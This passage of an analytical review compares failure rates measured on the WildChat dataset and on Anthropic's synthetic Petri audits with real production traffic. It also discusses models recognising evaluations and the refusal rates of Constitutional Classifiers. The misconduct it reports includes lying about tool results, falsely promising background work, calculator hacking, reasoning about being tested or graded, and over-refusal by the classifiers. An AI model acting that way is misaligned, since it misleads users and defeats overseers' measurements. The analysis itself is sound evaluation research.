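Researchers outside OpenAI cannot draw from ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues tested a public dataset, WildChat, whose users had chatted with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They took 100,000 random conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer. Failure rates in these answers differed from those in production by a mean factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the conversations came from recent private traffic. For a failure that occurs 10 times in 100,000 production answers, a factor of 2.44 means an estimate of about 24 or about 4, and a factor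 of 1.75 means about 18 or about 6.

That is surprisingly close, given how much WildChat's tasks differ from those in Bing Copilot's logs, and it is close enough to tell a common failure from a rare one. WildChat is much less useful for choosing between models. Using it to pick the better of two models gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, while guessing would be right half the time. This test is hard because the versions of GPT-5 often misbehaved at similar rates, but developers face the same kind of comparison when deciding whether to release an update.

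In June 2026, Sheahan and Carroll extended the analysis to five models, adding GPT-5 and the older o3. They found that 95% of WildChat's estimates fell within a factor of 11 of the production rate. Some estimates can therefore be wrong by an order of magnitude even when the average error is a factor of 2 to 3.

The two documents report different mean errors for what appears to be the same measurement, which covers misconduct as opposed to disallowed content. Williams and colleagues report 2.5, or 3.1 if the grader cannot see the model's reasoning. Sheahan and Carroll report 3.6 and 4.0. They attribute such differences to the additional models. The lists of failures also differ slightly, with 19 in the post and 20 in the paper. In both sets of figures, hiding the reasoning raised the mean error only slightly, which is encouraging for outside auditors, who normally cannot see it.

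Estimates based on WildChat were least accurate for six failures that Sheahan and Carroll connect with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about what a tool returned or promising to keep working in the background. Errors for these six were about 37 times larger than for the remaining failures. That can't be a typical ratio, because nearly all the estimates were within a factor of 11. A handful of estimates that were wrong by a factor of a hundred or more would produce it, but a mean of 3.6 for misconduct must then have been averaged differently. A second measure that allows for chance in small counts also showed significantly larger errors for these six, so the evidence that their errors were larger is stronger than the evidence for the 37-fold ratio.

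The likely cause is that many WildChat conversations are short. About 67% of those sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. But old requests can also trigger new failures. GPT-5.1 resorted to calculator hacking about as often on WildChat as it did in ChatGPT, although WildChat's users were talking to models from years earlier. A failure that needs only an arithmetic request will show up in any dataset that contains such requests, but they won't trigger a failure that needs a long session with a code repository.

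An outside team could repeat the WildChat half of this work on any publicly accessible model, but only a company with its own users could repeat the comparison with production. Williams and colleagues urge other companies to do so. WildChat may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models unusually well, since it consists of conversations with their predecessors.

Neither document compares the same models' failure rates on a large set of generated requests with their failure rates in production, which would be the most direct test of synthetic data. A dataset built from a list of harms would almost certainly give wrong failure rates, because its proportions are chosen by hand. It is not known whether comparing two models on such a dataset would identify the better one more or less often than 63.9% of the time.

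### Whether models recognise tests

A test can also go wrong if the model recognizes it, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently with real users. Williams and colleagues gave complete records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each kind of conventional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations and 5.1% of simulated deployments.

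The reasoning used earlier for classifiers implies that the total variation distance between the evaluation records and production was at least 0.93. The similar figures for simulated and real conversations are weaker evidence, because a different detector might distinguish the two.

GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of its runs on alignment evaluations, compared with 0.018% of production conversations. It reasoned about how someone might grade or oversee it in 62% to 76% of the evaluation runs, compared with 0.12% of production conversations.

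These numbers are only indirect evidence about ordinary synthetic requests. The conventional evaluations were competition mathematics, research questions, programming tasks, and scenarios meant to elicit scheming or cheating. The detector mostly relied on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or instructions to save the result as "solution.py". A generated question about reading a daughter's messages has neither feature. The detector's false alarms in production, at 5%, came largely from people testing the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork, which suggests that it was detecting exams more than artificial writing.

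Some synthetic safety prompts are probably recognisable as synthetic. The invented request for a report on bossy head chefs is a plausible example, and a blunt request for help with a crime, with no context, may be another. If a response model recognises such prompts, its answers in the dataset could be more careful than the ones users get. The effect should matter less for WildGuardMix, because its builders told the models outright whether to comply.

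Researchers may be able to build tests that models do not recognise as tests. In a forum comment, Ivanov claims to have made scheming tests that were indistinguishable from production data. The comment includes no figures, and scheming tests need much more elaborate settings than a single harmful request.

### A synthetic test that agrees with real conversations

The best evidence in favour of synthetic tests comes from the same post by Sheahan and Carroll. They had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, then asked GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned answers without giving it a list of failures to look for. They compared the resulting ranking with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool. Petri's conversations are entirely synthetic, and its messages still read as artificial in places despite attempts to improve them.

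Eleven models appeared in both rankings. The rank correlation was 0.973, where 1 means the same order, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. These figures are consistent with one model being two places higher in one ranking than in the other.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the WildChat and Petri results, without choosing between them. Models' responses to WildChat's everyday requests may reflect a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs how they act when the stakes are high, which Petri's scenarios are designed to test. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as complying too readily, refusing the wrong things or making up facts. In that case, the results agree because both tests measure general quality, and the agreement provides little evidence about deception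 or resistance to oversight.

The second explanation seems safer, partly because both tests showed a similar trend across successive models. If companies have been improving many aspects of their models at once, any two reasonable tests will rank newer models above older ones, whether or not they measure the same thing. Comparing how the tests rank models within one generation would be more informative. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer some model names in the published Petri chart from release dates, which could introduce mistakes.

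The judge was an OpenAI model and could have been biased towards other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the models' ranking, but this doesn't rule out bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

The agreement is also measured against WildChat rather than production traffic. For versions of GPT-5, where production rates were available, tests on WildChat identified the better model less than two-thirds of the time. A synthetic test could therefore match WildChat almost perfectly when ranking models from several companies and still not help determine whether this month's version of a model harasses users more than last month's. The broad ranking may be enough for someone choosing a supplier.

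### Classifiers trained on synthetic data and run on real traffic

Anthropic trained classifiers on synthetic data and then measured how they performed with real users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes these classifiers, which check both users' messages to Anthropic's chatbot Claude and Claude's answers, and block harmful content. Anthropic generated the training data from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

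The first prototype refused far too many harmless requests. An updated version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 38 more refusals per 10,000 requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, or 5 per 10,000 requests, for that version's successor. The newer system combines separate classifiers with linear probes, very small classifiers that read the chatbot's internal activity.

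The system's low refusal rate is a success for synthetic training data on one of the two errors a guard can make, refusing harmless requests. Unlike most figures in this field, the refusal rate can be measured without labels. If the system refuses 5 requests in 10,000, it refuses at most 5 harmless ones, however harm is defined. By contrast, Lin and colleagues' classifier trained on ToxiGen flagged roughly a third of the harmless requests in ToxicChat.

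The classifiers had an easier task in one respect, because few ordinary conversations come close to discussing how to make chemical weapons. A guard for harassment or sexual content has to judge many ordinary conversations that are close to the boundary. Because it has users, Anthropic could also monitor refusals on real traffic and adjust the system, which the builder of a public dataset cannot do. That feedback may have contributed as much as the generated examples to the fall from the prototype's refusal rate to 0.38 points and then to 0.05%.

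When harmful requests are rare, a small change in the refusal rate can make a large difference to precision, the share of refusals that are correct. Suppose that 10 in 100,000 requests seek prohibited help and the classifiers catch nine of them. About 2% of refusals would be correct if there were 380 per 100,000 requests, compared with 18% if there were 50.

The nine in that example are an assumption, because recall can't be calculated from a refusal rate. Attacks by hired testers measure how well the classifiers withstand people who know what the classifiers are meant to detect and are trying to defeat them. To learn what real users get past the classifiers, Anthropic would have to search the traffic they let through. If one in 10,000 of those requests were harmful, reviewers would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.
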